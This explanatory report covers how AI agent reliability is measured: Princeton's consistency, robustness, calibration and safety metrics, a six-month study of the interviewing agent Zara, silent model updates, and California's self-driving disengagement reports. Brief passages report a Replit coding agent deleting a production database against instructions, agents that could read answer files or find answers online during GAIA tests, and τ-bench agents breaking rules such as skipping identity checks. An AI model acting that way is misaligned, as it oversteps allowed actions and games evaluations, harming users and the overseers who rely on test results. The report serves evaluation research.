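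The environment test changes the format of information but not its meaning. For example, a field called "flight_number" becomes "flightNumber", and 14:00 becomes 2:00 PM. Most agents handle these changes well, though Rabanser and colleagues note that real companies make larger ones, such as moving to a new version of a database.

Rewording the instructions separates the agents much more clearly. On GAIA, prompt robustness ranges from 0.66 to 1.00. Rewording hurts performance less on τ-bench, where agents have fewer possible actions and a slight misreading is less likely to change their course of action completely.

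GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, adding typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments to imitate real users. The team cleaned up the formatting and discarded very short rewordings, but describes no check that the rest kept the original meaning or difficulty. One sample question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A rewording names Paris, so the agent no longer has to identify the city. Other rewordings could make a question harder, so some score differences may come from the wording of particular questions.

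### When an agent should hand over

An agent can pass risky tasks to a person only if there is some way to tell them from safe ones. The calibration and discrimination metrics test whether the agent's stated confidence can be used for this.

Suppose two agents each get 80 of 100 tasks right. The first reports 80% confidence on every task, so its calibration is perfect, but its confidence scores don't help staff choose which tasks to check. The second reports 95% on the tasks it gets right and 60% on those it gets wrong. Its calibration is 0.84, but its discrimination is perfect, so staff can find all 20 failures by checking the tasks below 90%.

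Calibration is still useful for choosing the cutoff. If a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $20, checking a task is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 10%. A company can apply this rule directly only if tasks the agent rates at 90% confidence succeed about 90% of the time. The Brier score combines both qualities; it is 0.84 for the first agent and 0.93 for the second.

Calibration has improved in recent models, but discrimination has not improved consistently. Princeton University's *Provider* page for Google shows that calibration on GAIA rose from 0.71 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.79 for Gemini 3.5 Flash, while discrimination fell from 0.75 to 0.57. On τ-bench, Gemini 3.5 Flash's discrimination was 0.52, barely better than the 0.50 expected from random guesses. A company that used this agent's confidence to choose which customer requests to review would do little better than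 choosing at random. Discrimination on τ-bench improved for OpenAI's models, from 0.57 for GPT-5.2 to 0.72 for GPT-5.5.

Errors in a benchmark can make these scores worse than they should be. If an agent gives a correct answer with high confidence and the answer key is wrong, the agent looks overconfident. Gemini 2.5 Pro has a calibration score of 0.56 on the original τ-bench tasks and 0.77 on the 26 verified ones.

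The team asked for the agent's confidence after it had finished the task, which also limits what the scores can show about when an agent should hand over to a person. At that point, a person could still review a GAIA answer, but the agent might already have issued a refund. To decide when an agent should ask for help before acting, researchers would need to measure its confidence during the task.

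None of the metrics counts human interventions, because no person helps the agents during the tests. Software plays the customer in τ-bench, and its replies are part of the task. Handing a request to staff can lower an agent's accuracy. If the correct outcome is a refund and the agent sensibly hands the request over, the database doesn't change and the task counts as a failure. In their post, Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that collaboration between agents and people is "woefully under-theorized and under-measured".

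The paper's appendix includes a measure close to an intervention rate. It plots how accuracy changes when an agent keeps only the tasks on which it is most confident. If an agent reached 95% accuracy by keeping 60% of its tasks, people would have to handle the other 40%. On GAIA, most agents become somewhat more accurate this way. On τ-bench, most of the curves look no better than random selection, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 show modest ability, according to the appendix. A standard report could include the share of tasks an agent must hand over to reach a stated accuracy. This share would be easier to compare between agents than intervention rates, which vary with users' habits.

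### Why safety stays out of the overall score

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability and robustness. Consistency is the average of the outcome, action and resource scores, with the two action metrics sharing one third of the weight. Robustness is the average of its three metrics, and predictability is the Brier score.

Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because averaging can hide a rare disaster. They calculate it as:

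Safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations)

Suppose an agent deletes a customer database in 1% of its tasks and breaks no rules in the rest. If each deletion has the maximum severity of 1, the agent's safety score is 0.99. If it scored 0.80 on each of the other three dimensions, including safety in the average would raise its overall score from 0.80 to about 0.85, even though a company should reject the agent for deleting databases.

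Claude 3 Haiku shows the same problem at the other extreme. It broke at least one rule in 64% of τ-bench attempts and has a safety score of 0.55. Its overall reliability is 0.70, and averaging in safety would lower this only to 0.66. The Princeton team therefore treats any decline in safety as a reason to stop and investigate, whatever the other scores are.

Newer models break fewer rules. On τ-bench, the most common violations are incorrect charges and refunds. The rules also cover identity checks, unauthorised changes and customers who try to persuade the agent to break company policy. An agent can violate a rule without causing harm, for example by skipping an identity check for a genuine customer.

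The severity scores need more caution than the violation rates. GPT-5.5 broke a rule in five of its 78 τ-bench attempts (6.4%), so its severity score of 0.40 depends on GPT-4o's ratings of five conversations. The formula that converts these ratings into a score is also lenient. GPT-4o rates each error from 0 to 10, and its instructions describe 6 to 8 as high severity, with exposed personal data as an example, but the formula treats these ratings as medium and gives them a weight of 0.5.

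The Princeton team argues that this kind of testing could have exposed the weaknesses behind several well-known failures. In one, a Replit coding agent deleted a production database despite instructions not to. A test for destructive actions would plausibly have caught this, but the team matched the incidents to metrics afterwards and did not test the products involved.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

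The paper's main conclusion is that 24 months of new models brought large gains in accuracy and only small gains in reliability. A selection of scores, with GPT-5.5's GAIA results from Princeton University's *Agent* page for that model, shows why the answer depends on the benchmark:

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
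| GPT-5.2, τ-bench | 60.3% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.5, τ-bench | 79.5% | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, GAIA | 52.5% | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, GAIA | 76.2% | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.5, GAIA | 62.8% | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, accuracy on τ-bench rose by 19 percentage points and reliability by 0.08, but reliability had less room to rise. GPT-5.5 failed 48% less often than GPT-5.2, and its distance from a perfect reliability score shrank by about 40%, so reliability improved almost as much as accuracy in proportional terms. Reliability lagged much more clearly on GAIA, where Gemini 3.1 Pro failed half as often as Gemini 2.5 Pro but its distance from perfect reliability shrank by only about a fifth. Princeton University also found that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than their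 predecessors.

The way the overall score is calculated makes large gains unlikely. Averaged over both benchmarks, the 15 agents' accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, but their reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent with low accuracy can still get a respectable reliability score if it fails the same tasks every time, including when its tools break.

Part of the score also rises automatically with accuracy. If an agent reports the same confidence on every task, equal to its true success rate, its Brier score is 0.76 at 60% accuracy and 0.84 at 80%, even though its confidence gives no indication of which tasks it will fail. Some of the improvement in predictability may therefore come from accuracy alone, which supports the paper's view that agents have made little progress in recognising their own mistakes.

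Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability metrics still matter because today's agents are far from perfect. This is their reply to the common objection that the metrics won't matter once agents are accurate enough. They agree that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, but estimate in their post that unattended, high-stakes work needs an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before reliability stops being a separate concern. An airline that processes 10,000 refunds a day would have 100 errors a day at 99% accuracy and one every ten days at 99.999%.

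The objection is partly right. An agent with 99% accuracy must have an outcome consistency of at least 0.96, so that metric would no longer distinguish between good agents. Discrimination would matter even more, because staff would need a way to find 100 bad refunds among 10,000. The paper also argues that researchers keep designing harder benchmarks, so accuracy on them will stay well below 100%. This argument is weaker for someone automating a fixed job, such as an airline's refunds, because the job doesn't get harder when a new benchmark comes out.

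The Princeton researchers also acknowledge that they could be wrong if reliability keeps improving in a straight line, since it would then reach 100% in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They chose their metrics before running the experiments, which reduces the risk that they picked measures to fit their conclusion.

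The narrow range of tests is a more serious weakness. Airline customer service and short research questions leave out most of the work people give agents. Attempts were limited to ten minutes on GAIA and five on τ-bench, so the results don't cover the long stretches of independent work that Anthropic recorded in Claude Code. The team also used only one scaffold per benchmark, although Starace's experiments showed how much a scaffold can change a model's results on GAIA. A different scaffold that checked the agent's work might make the same model much more consistent.

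The team also found problems with its own GAIA scaffold. Agents could open a file that contained the correct answers, infer from file paths which benchmark they were taking, and find copies of the answers online. A missing software component also made them fail every task involving one type of spreadsheet, which would have counted as perfect consistency. The team has fixed these faults and documented the changes. The faults show how easily a test setup can affect a reliability score.

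### The tracker and other public figures

The tracker's newest entries are GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. The most recent of these, Gemini 3.5 Flash, came out on 19 May 2026, so the conclusion that reliability lags behind accuracy doesn't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. The Princeton group has stopped adding models to its older accuracy leaderboard while it concentrates on reliability, according to the university's *TAU-bench Airline* page.

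Rabanser and colleagues announced plans for a "reliability index" alongside the first version of the paper, to help researchers and companies follow progress. The index would be most useful if it kept old versions of the tests and scores, because otherwise a correction like the one to outcome consistency could look like a change in the agents. The current scores come from models in research scaffolds, so the index would also need to retest the same deployed products regularly to show how they change.

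METR, the evaluator whose estimate Anthropic cited, instead publishes time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that an agent completes with a given probability, such as 50% or 80%. The 80% figure is closer to what a cautious buyer needs, but it is still an average. An agent with an 80% horizon of one hour fails about a fifth of hour-long tasks, and the figure doesn't show whether it fails the same tasks each time or gives any warning. Reporting pass^k for each task length would show whether it fails the same tasks repeatedly.

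### Advice to NIST

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drafted AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for testing language models with automated benchmarks. On 31 March 2026, the Princeton researchers responded with *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft*. They asked NIST to make reliability a standard goal of evaluation alongside capability, particularly for agents.

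Several of their requests would change how evaluators run tests. The draft lets evaluators adjust the number of attempts per task to balance cost against uncertainty, but the researchers want repeated attempts to be a basic requirement. They also ask for reworded prompts, deliberate faults and a record of the agent's confidence, which the draft doesn't mention.

For published results, they recommend reporting separate scores for the four dimensions, the variation between runs of each task, and the worst outcomes as well as the average. They want evaluators to release transcripts, since a final score can't show that an agent skipped an identity check before issuing a correct refund. They also want evaluators to state whether a result applies to an agent that works alone or to one whose output a person reviews.

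The comment cites NIST's definition of reliability, which requires performance without failure for a given time under given conditions. The twelve metrics don't measure this, a limitation acknowledged in the June version of the paper. NIST could still adopt the best-supported parts of the advice, repeated runs and fuller reporting, without accepting the overall score. The advice doesn't include recording how often a person had to help, so an evaluator could follow all of it and still publish nothing about human intervention.

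## An interviewing agent scored over six months

The Princeton tests compare many models on fixed tasks. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) follows one agent at work from March to August 2026, while its software, users and reviewers all changed. The raw scores were almost flat, but after correcting for a stricter reviewer who joined partway through, the researchers found that the agent had improved.

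### The agent and its records

The agent, Zara, interviews job candidates by video call for micro1, a company that recruits professionals for AI training and other remote work. The researchers estimate that it carried out between 32,000 and 91,000 interviews a week.

The main data are 2,611 recorded interviews, which reviewers watched and scored in 14 batches, about one every two weeks. They used a checklist with nine categories, including conversation structure, delays, interruptions and whether sound and picture stayed in sync. The agent's "stability index" is the average of its nine category scores. Reviewers also flagged critical failures, such as a dropped session, and rated their overall impression from 1 to 10.

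Zhang and Esposito also reconstructed a change log from the agent's code repository. It shows three releases, on 12 April, 16 July and 29 July, that changed how the agent behaved in real interviews. From May, they had daily counts of the support tickets that candidates file when they have a problem.

These records don't show whether anyone stepped in during an interview, so they can't provide an intervention rate. Reports on interventions have the same problem with reviewers, because someone has to judge whether each intervention was a correction or a change of mind.

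### Separating a strict reviewer from a worse agent

Suppose Ann scores all of May's interviews and gives an average of 80 out of 100. In June she scores half the interviews and gives an average of 84, while Ben scores the other half and gives 74. The overall average falls from 80 to 79, probably because Ben is stricter. He and Ann scored the same agent in the same month, yet his average was ten points lower. Adding ten points to his scores gives a June average of 84, four points higher than in May. If Ben had scored every June interview, the average would have been 74, and nobody could have told whether he was strict or the agent had got worse.

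At micro1, reviewer A scored interviews in every batch and worked alone until 21 May, when reviewer B joined and took about half of each batch. (A third reviewer scored 47 interviews in a single batch.) Zhang and Esposito apply the same reasoning to all the batches at once, using a regression in which:

Score = agent's reliability in that batch + reviewer's severity + noise

They set A's severity to zero and estimate B's from the differences between the two reviewers within each batch. This gives one reliability estimate per batch, on A's scale. The method assumes that neither reviewer received harder interviews than the other and that the difference in severity between them stayed the same.

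The batch estimates are still noisy, because a batch may happen to include many candidates with bad connections. The second step therefore models reliability as a hidden quantity that can change between batches, and each batch estimate as an imprecise measurement of it. The model estimates how much reliability usually changes in a week, then combines each measurement with those before and after it, giving more weight to the precise ones. For example, the last batch had only 35 interviews and no critical failures. An agent with a 2.5% failure rate would produce such a batch about 41% of the time, so the model treats it as only weak evidence of improvement.

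Reviewer B scored the agent 0.79 standard deviations lower than reviewer A did, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores between interviews. Differences between batches explain only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while batch and reviewer together explain 16.2%.

A single correction for B would not work for every measure. B scored 1.40 standard deviations lower than A on delays, where reviewers must judge when a pause is too long, but only 0.13 lower on conversation structure. B was more lenient about critical failures, flagging them 2.2 percentage points less often in the same batches.

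### What improved and what did not

The raw index barely rose, gaining 0.002 standard deviations a month. After the correction it rose by 0.102 a month, and the smoothed estimate rose by 0.53 between 29 March and 10 August. Reviewer A's scores alone, which need no correction, rose by 0.124 a month, so the improvement doesn't depend on how the researchers adjusted B's scores.

Most of the clear improvement was in conversation structure, where the share of interviews with at least one fault fell from 63% to 23%. Four of the nine categories showed no change, partly because the agent already scored nearly perfectly in some of them.

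The critical failure rate rose from 2.8% in March to 6.3% in early May, then fell to 2.5% in August. Even at the lowest weekly volume, 2.5% is about 800 interviews. Some of these failures may be faults in the recording software, which could overwrite the first part of an interview when a candidate reconnected.

Around the April release, the index rose by 0.20 standard deviations while the critical failure rate rose by 4.7 percentage points. A company that published only the index would have presented this release as an improvement. For this reason, Zhang and Esposito recommend reporting each category separately.

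The largest jump in the index, 0.34 standard deviations, came between the batches of 21 May and 1 June, seven weeks after the most recent release. The April release may have taken time to show its full effect, or somebody may have changed a setting that the repository doesn't record. The voice model's supplier may also have updated the model without changing its name. The mix of candidates was changing too, as software jobs grew from 17% of interviews in March to 27% in May.

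The correction may also account for part of the jump. B had only just started, and in the 1 June batch B scored 0.53 below A instead of the usual 0.79. Adding 0.79 to B's half of the batch makes the whole batch look about 0.13 better than it does from A's scores alone.

### How an evaluation goes out of date

Just after an evaluation, a company knows its agent's reliability fairly precisely. Each week after that, reliability may rise or fall by an unknown amount. Some of these movements cancel out, so uncertainty grows more slowly than time does:

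Uncertainty after h weeks = √(P + q × h)

P is the variance (the squared uncertainty) at the last evaluation, and q is the variance that each week adds. Zhang and Esposito estimate that weekly movement not explained by the changes they logged has a standard deviation of 0.086, so q is about 0.0074. Their forecasts imply a P of about 0.0025.

| Weeks since last evaluation | Uncertainty (standard deviations of the index) |
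|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.30 |

After about five weeks, the uncertainty reaches 0.20, which equals the change around the April release, the largest of the three. There is then roughly a one-in-three chance that the agent has become better or worse by more than 0.20. A company that cared about changes of 0.10 would need a new evaluation after about one week.

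The five-week figure is very imprecise, with a 95% interval from 1 to 21 weeks. Fourteen batches are too few to measure drift well, and the index moved in a few steps instead of a little each week. If the researchers leave out the late-May jump as well as the three releases, their best estimate of weekly drift is zero, so the five-week figure depends largely on one unexplained jump. The estimate of the April change is uncertain too, because it is based on only two batches before the release and two after it.

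The researchers also derive how often a company should evaluate its agent:

Best interval = √(2 × cost of a batch ÷ (cost of uncertainty × q))

The company should evaluate half as often if batches cost four times as much, and more often if the agent drifts faster. The researchers couldn't calculate the best interval for micro1 because they didn't know what failures cost the company.

### Models and agents that change without notice

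micro1 would find it hard to detect a supplier's update, but such changes are common enough to take seriously. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints (hosted models that customers call over the internet) every hour for more than four months. They sent each one the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to possible next pieces of text. A lasting shift in these probabilities suggests a change in the model, its instructions or the hardware.

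Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or roughly one per endpoint every 14 months. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two other providers, Lambda and Nebius, declined to give details when asked about suspected changes. The method is cheap and sensitive, but it can't show whether a change made the answers better or worse.

Customers can rarely settle the matter from public documents. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model providers and found that only two publish which dated version a general name such as "gpt-5" currently refers to. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in 19 months. None of the nine gives outsiders a way to confirm that the model they are using is the one in the published safety tests.

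Chat products are even harder to track. In *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026), researchers asked Claude Sonnet 5 every day when its training data ended. On six of 29 days it gave a different date, and its writing and judgements also changed on those days. This suggests users were getting a different model or configuration under the same name.

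An agent can also get worse while its model stays the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, three changes made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning, introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, and added an instruction to write less. It had told users about the first change. Its internal tests did not at first reproduce the problems users reported. The API was unaffected, so tests of the model through the API would have missed all three changes.

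Changes like these could alter an intervention rate, but there is little direct evidence. *Agent Drift* (2026) uses a simulation to project that drifting agents could need 3.2 times as much human intervention.

### What the study cannot show

Zhang and Esposito do not claim that evaluation improved Zara. Micro1 evaluated the agent throughout, so there is no unevaluated agent to compare it with. The change log contains no reference to a reviewer's finding. Engineers made 63% of their groups of code changes within a week of a batch's sign-off date, slightly less than the 67% expected by chance.

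The support tickets are consistent with the direction of the scores. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, and the number of them per interview fell by 7% a month. The total number of interview tickets didn't fall, because interviews roughly doubled between May and September. The share of applicants who came through referrals dropped from 79% for jobs posted in April to 44% for jobs posted in August, and people from different sources may complain more or less readily.

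The correction also can't detect a change in standards that both reviewers share. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) found such a change among people who compared anonymous answers from pairs of unchanged models. The share of votes that rated both answers as bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among voters who stayed on the platform. If micro1's reviewers also became stricter, Zara improved by more than 0.53 standard deviations. Their written checklist may have limited this effect. Having reviewers rescore a fixed set of old recordings every few months would reveal any change in their standards.

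The checklist can miss serious problems. When micro1 tested a version of Zara that it never released to candidates, reviewers' average overall impression fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10 by early summer, while the checklist scores barely moved.

Both researchers have ties to micro1's work, and Esposito has a direct stake in it. Micro1's page for Esposito and Zhang's *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) lists Esposito as the company's chief economist and Zhang as affiliated with Harvard University. Micro1 also sells evaluation. In the company post *The AI Scaling Bottleneck* (2026), Kaur, one of its sales directors, promotes a managed service that controls for reviewer drift. A study showing that evaluations expire within weeks and need careful human review helps to sell that service. However, the paper reports the rise in critical failures and makes no causal claim, and the wide interval for its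 five-week figure would be of little use in advertising.

Other companies can use the method, but they shouldn't use micro1's five weeks. Zara is a single agent, and many of its failures involve sound and video, which a coding agent doesn't have. Zhang and Esposito expect less unexplained movement in an agent whose settings are all logged and whose supplier provides fixed, dated models, and more in one whose supplier can replace the model at any time.

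### What a report over time needs to record

A series of reliability figures needs information that a single test result can do without:

| Entry | What to record | What it would have clarified for Zara |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | When the agent did the work and when reviewers scored it | Whether engineers had a finding before they changed the code; scores typically arrived a week after the interview |
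| Versions | Every change to code, prompts and settings, with the date it reached users | Whether an unlogged change caused the late-May jump |
| Reviewers | How many cases each person scored, how their work overlapped and how far apart their scores were | Why the raw index was flat |
| Outside suppliers | The exact model version, whether the supplier can change it, and the results of regular checks | Whether the voice model changed under the same name |
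| Expiry | The date after which readers shouldn't rely on the figures, and the size of change used to set it | Whether the August figures still applied in October |

An AI judge also counts as a reviewer. If Anthropic replaced the version of Claude that classifies interruptions, the share of interruptions labelled as corrections could change even if users' behaviour didn't. Running the old and new judges on the same records for a while would show how much of the change came from the judge.

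Zara's last batch was on 24 August, so with a five-week limit its figures would have expired on 28 September. The paper is dated October, when, by its own estimate, the figures were already too old to rule out a change as large as the one around the April release.

A fixed date is not enough, because a release or a supplier's update can make a figure obsolete the next day. Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the kind of change. A large shift in a model's capabilities or refusal rate would require a full new evaluation, while a measurable drift in its answers would require updated documentation. Providers would have a set time to disclose changes to components such as the system prompt or a safety filter. An agent's intervention rate should also expire when its tools or approval rules change.

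## California's disengagement reports for self-driving cars

Micro1 studied its own agent and published the results voluntarily, but California required reports from every company that tested self-driving cars on its public roads. For more than a decade, these companies had to report each year how far their cars drove themselves and how often the autonomous mode switched off because of a failure or a safety concern, which is called a disengagement. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dropped the requirement in April 2026. Journalists and campaigners had for years used the reports for rankings that the DMV said the data couldn't support.

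### What companies had to file

The testing rules took effect on 16 September 2014, according to the history note in *Cal. Code Regs. tit. 13 § 227.00*. Autoblog's *No sleeping in your autonomous car, warns California* (2014) reprints the original text. A company had to report a disengagement when the technology failed or when safety required the test driver to take control immediately. Taking the wheel to park at the end of a shift didn't count. The DMV explained at the time that it wanted to keep companies from "reporting each common or routine disengagement". Waymo quoted this remark in its filing for 2016, and WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition* repeats it.

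Each report was due on 1 January and covered the twelve months to the end of November. It gave the road type and cause of each disengagement. It also gave the miles each car had driven in autonomous mode each month. The 2014 version also required the time drivers took to assume control after a warning. A later version, *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* in the California Code of Regulations, omits this. It instead requires reports to state whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger ended autonomous mode, and to include a description that a non-technical person can understand.

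The disengagement reports left out much driving, because they didn't have to cover simulations, driving on private roads or in other states, or systems that need constant supervision by a driver. Companies also didn't have to include cars operating under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service.

### The last reports

The final set covers December 2024 to November 2025. In that time test cars drove more than 9 million miles on California's roads, according to California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026). The total had been about 4.5 million the year before, as California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) records. Three companies drove about half of the 9 million miles. Their figures come from a press release by a campaign group, Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV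 Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*:

| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 16 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 52 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 1,549 |

Zoox drove three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo and 94 times as many as Nuro. Chance can't explain the order. If disengagements happen at random, Zoox's 20 are compatible with a long-run average of one every 39,000 to 99,000 miles, approximately, and Waymo's 174 with one every 17,000 to 22,000, so the ranges don't overlap. But Zoox may have better software, easier streets or a narrower definition of what has to be reported, and the table doesn't show which of these explain the difference.

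Consumer Watchdog also misreads the average in its press release by concluding that Nuro's cars couldn't go 700 miles without human help. A car that disengages at random, on average once every 646 miles, will still complete about a third of 700-mile stretches without disengaging. Consumer Watchdog was campaigning at the time against a ballot measure from Uber, Nuro's partner, and the headline suited that campaign.

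### How the figure became a ranking

Crashes would be a more direct measure of safety, but serious ones are rare. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that it takes hundreds of millions of miles to show a difference in severe outcomes. At 9 million test miles a year for all companies together, even 200 million would take 22 years. Every company had to record its disengagements, which were frequent enough to count every year.

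News outlets began using the reports to rank companies. The Robot Report listed miles per disengagement for 2018, with Waymo first at 11,017, Cruise second at 5,205 and Zoox at 1,923. The comparison was already an annual news story when a DMV spokesman told Claims Journal (2020) that the reports were not meant for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about their technology.

Waymo and Cruise have both publicised their disengagement rates and criticised the metric. Waymo (2019) announced that its rate had halved to 0.09 disengagements per 1,000 miles, and wrote that the reports help the state understand how well a self-driving car is doing its job. A year later it said on Twitter that the metric gave no "relevant insights" into what its system could do. In January 2020, Cruise's founder, Kyle Vogt, called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial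 use. After the next set of reports, The Robot Report noted that Cruise was advertising an average of one reportable disengagement per 28,520 miles. This inconsistency makes the companies unreliable sources on the metric's value, though their objections were mostly right.

### Why the ranking misled

Cruise did all its Californian testing in San Francisco, while Waymo and Zoox also drove in suburbs and on freeways, where people tend to intervene less often. Readers could not adjust for this difference because companies reported the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles driven. For example, readers could count the disengagements on freeways but could not calculate the rate per freeway mile.

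The rule required test drivers to watch the car continuously, but each company decided when they should take over. A company that tells its drivers to act at the first doubt will record more disengagements than one that tells them to wait until they are sure they need to, and its test may well be safer. Pete Kelly, who ran the research firm LMC Automotive, told Claims Journal that policymakers should specify when a driver ought to take control.

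After a takeover, someone at the company had to judge whether safety had required it. In practice each company decided for itself what counted as a disengagement, as The Robot Report observed of the 2023 filings. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) uses "disengagement" for every time the autonomous mode ends, and notes that California defines the term more narrowly. It also describes simulations of what would have happened if the driver had not stepped in. A company that used such simulations to decide what to report could leave out any takeover where the simulated car avoided a collision.

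Apple's cars went from about one mile per disengagement in 2018 to 118 in 2019, while the company cut its test mileage sharply. Software rarely becomes a hundred times better in a year, so a change in where the cars drove or what Apple counted is a more likely explanation. The commentator Brad Templeton had already found the 2018 figure ridiculous, and in Brad Ideas' *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* he called disengagements "a messy statistic" because different teams report different things. Tesla reported no disengagements in 2019, but it reported only one 12-mile drive, which was too short to show how reliable its system was.

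A ranking also gives companies a reason to change how they test. Fenwick's *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road* argues that the metric rewards testing in easier conditions. A company could do its hardest testing in Arizona or Florida, which had no disclosure requirement. It could also have the driver take the wheel a block before a difficult junction. The company wouldn't have to report this planned handover, and the difficult stretch wouldn't count towards its autonomous miles. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, described a milder form of this to Claims Journal, saying that drivers who feel watched may hesitate to switch the system on.

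Late takeovers are the most dangerous possibility. If a driver waits one more second, the car may handle the situation and avoid a disengagement, or it may crash. A safety metric shouldn't encourage drivers to wait, although Urmson described only the incentive, not a case in which a company had acted on it.

Finally, disengagements are a poor proxy for crashes. One analysis of the Californian data, reviewed in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), found an average of one accident for every 178 disengagements. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) gives the best rate in 2019 as 76 disengagements per million miles, compared with an estimated 4.7 crashes per million miles for cars across the United States. This 16-fold difference does not measure how dangerous the self-driving car was relative to a human driver, because a disengagement records only that a person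 intervened, and the filings contain too little about each event to work out how many would otherwise have ended in a collision.

Lin and colleagues conclude from such problems that a record can be accurate and useful for its original purpose but still not support a comparison. For a comparison, the recorded event has to represent the ability in question, and the amount of work, the conditions and the way of recording events all have to match. Driving more miles in California would not have fixed any of these problems.

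### What the reports were good for

The reports were nevertheless public, regular and compulsory. In 2020 Claims Journal called them the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. A federal order of 2021 also made companies report certain crashes, but Lin and colleagues note that those reports don't adjust for how much the cars drove. Consumer Watchdog had earlier defended the disengagement reports as "a window into the state of self-driving technology", in a statement that Automotive Testing Technology International reported. The DMV also enforced the reporting requirement, suspending Kaizr's permit in February 2021 for testing on public roads without filing a report.

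Jim McPherson, a transport lawyer, accepted some of the companies' objections but found others "disingenuous". The companies complained that the numbers lacked context, but the rule required them to supply context in writing, and McPherson thought they weren't properly explaining the circumstances of each disengagement.

The data were most useful for following one company over time, because a company's test area, instructions to drivers and reading of the rule usually vary less from year to year than between companies. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021) used the dates of disengagements and each car's monthly mileage to model how companies' disengagement rates changed over two years. In a simpler example, Nuro's last filings show disengagements rising from 103 in 210,544 miles to 244 in 157,561, so the average distance between them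 fell from 2,044 miles to 646. The change is far too large to be chance. It doesn't prove that Nuro's software got worse, but it gives a regulator good reason to ask what happened.

Even one company's figures may not be comparable from year to year. Waymo reported 21 disengagements in 2020 and 292 in 2021, and its rate per mile almost quadrupled. According to TechYes, the company attributed the increase to the introduction of a new vehicle. The exemption for commercial service distorts the figures more gradually. Once a company moves its most dependable cars into paid service, the reports cover only the cars that still need testing, so its reported rate could get worse even as its fleet improved overall. A bill in the California Legislature would have required disengagement reports from deployed cars as well, starting in July 2025, but those cars were still exempt in the final set of reports.

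### The 2026 replacement

The California DMV published draft rules in April 2025. Companies collectively opposed any expansion of disengagement reporting and argued that other measures were more relevant to safety. In its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text*, issued that December, the DMV accepted the argument and replaced disengagements with a narrower event. The final rules followed on 28 April 2026.

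California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives "overreporting of routine, non-safety-related deactivations" as the main reason for the change. It says the old rule covered "any deactivation of autonomous mode, including precautionary or routine interventions", but the old text covered only failures and takeovers that safety required. The DMV had chosen that wording to exclude routine events. Some companies may have reported them anyway, out of caution or because they read the rule differently, but Zoox can hardly have done so, with 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles. Uneven reporting fits the evidence better than general overreporting, and clearer definitions might have fixed it.

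The new definitions are in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*:

| | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| Event with a test driver | Autonomous mode ends because the technology failed or because safety required the driver to take over at once | The driver takes over in response to a system failure, meaning a malfunction that keeps the system from doing its part of the driving reliably |
| Event without a driver | Autonomous mode ends because safety required it | The car is immobilised; the company reports how long it stood and how it was moved |
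| Hard braking | No entry | Braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by 3 m/s (about 7 mph) or more, where the limit is 35 mph or higher |
| Miles | Per car and month | Per car and month, split between tests with and without a driver |
| Location of an event | Type of road | Coordinates |
| Who ended autonomous mode | Technology, driver, remote operator or passenger | No entry |
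| Filing | Yearly | Monthly |

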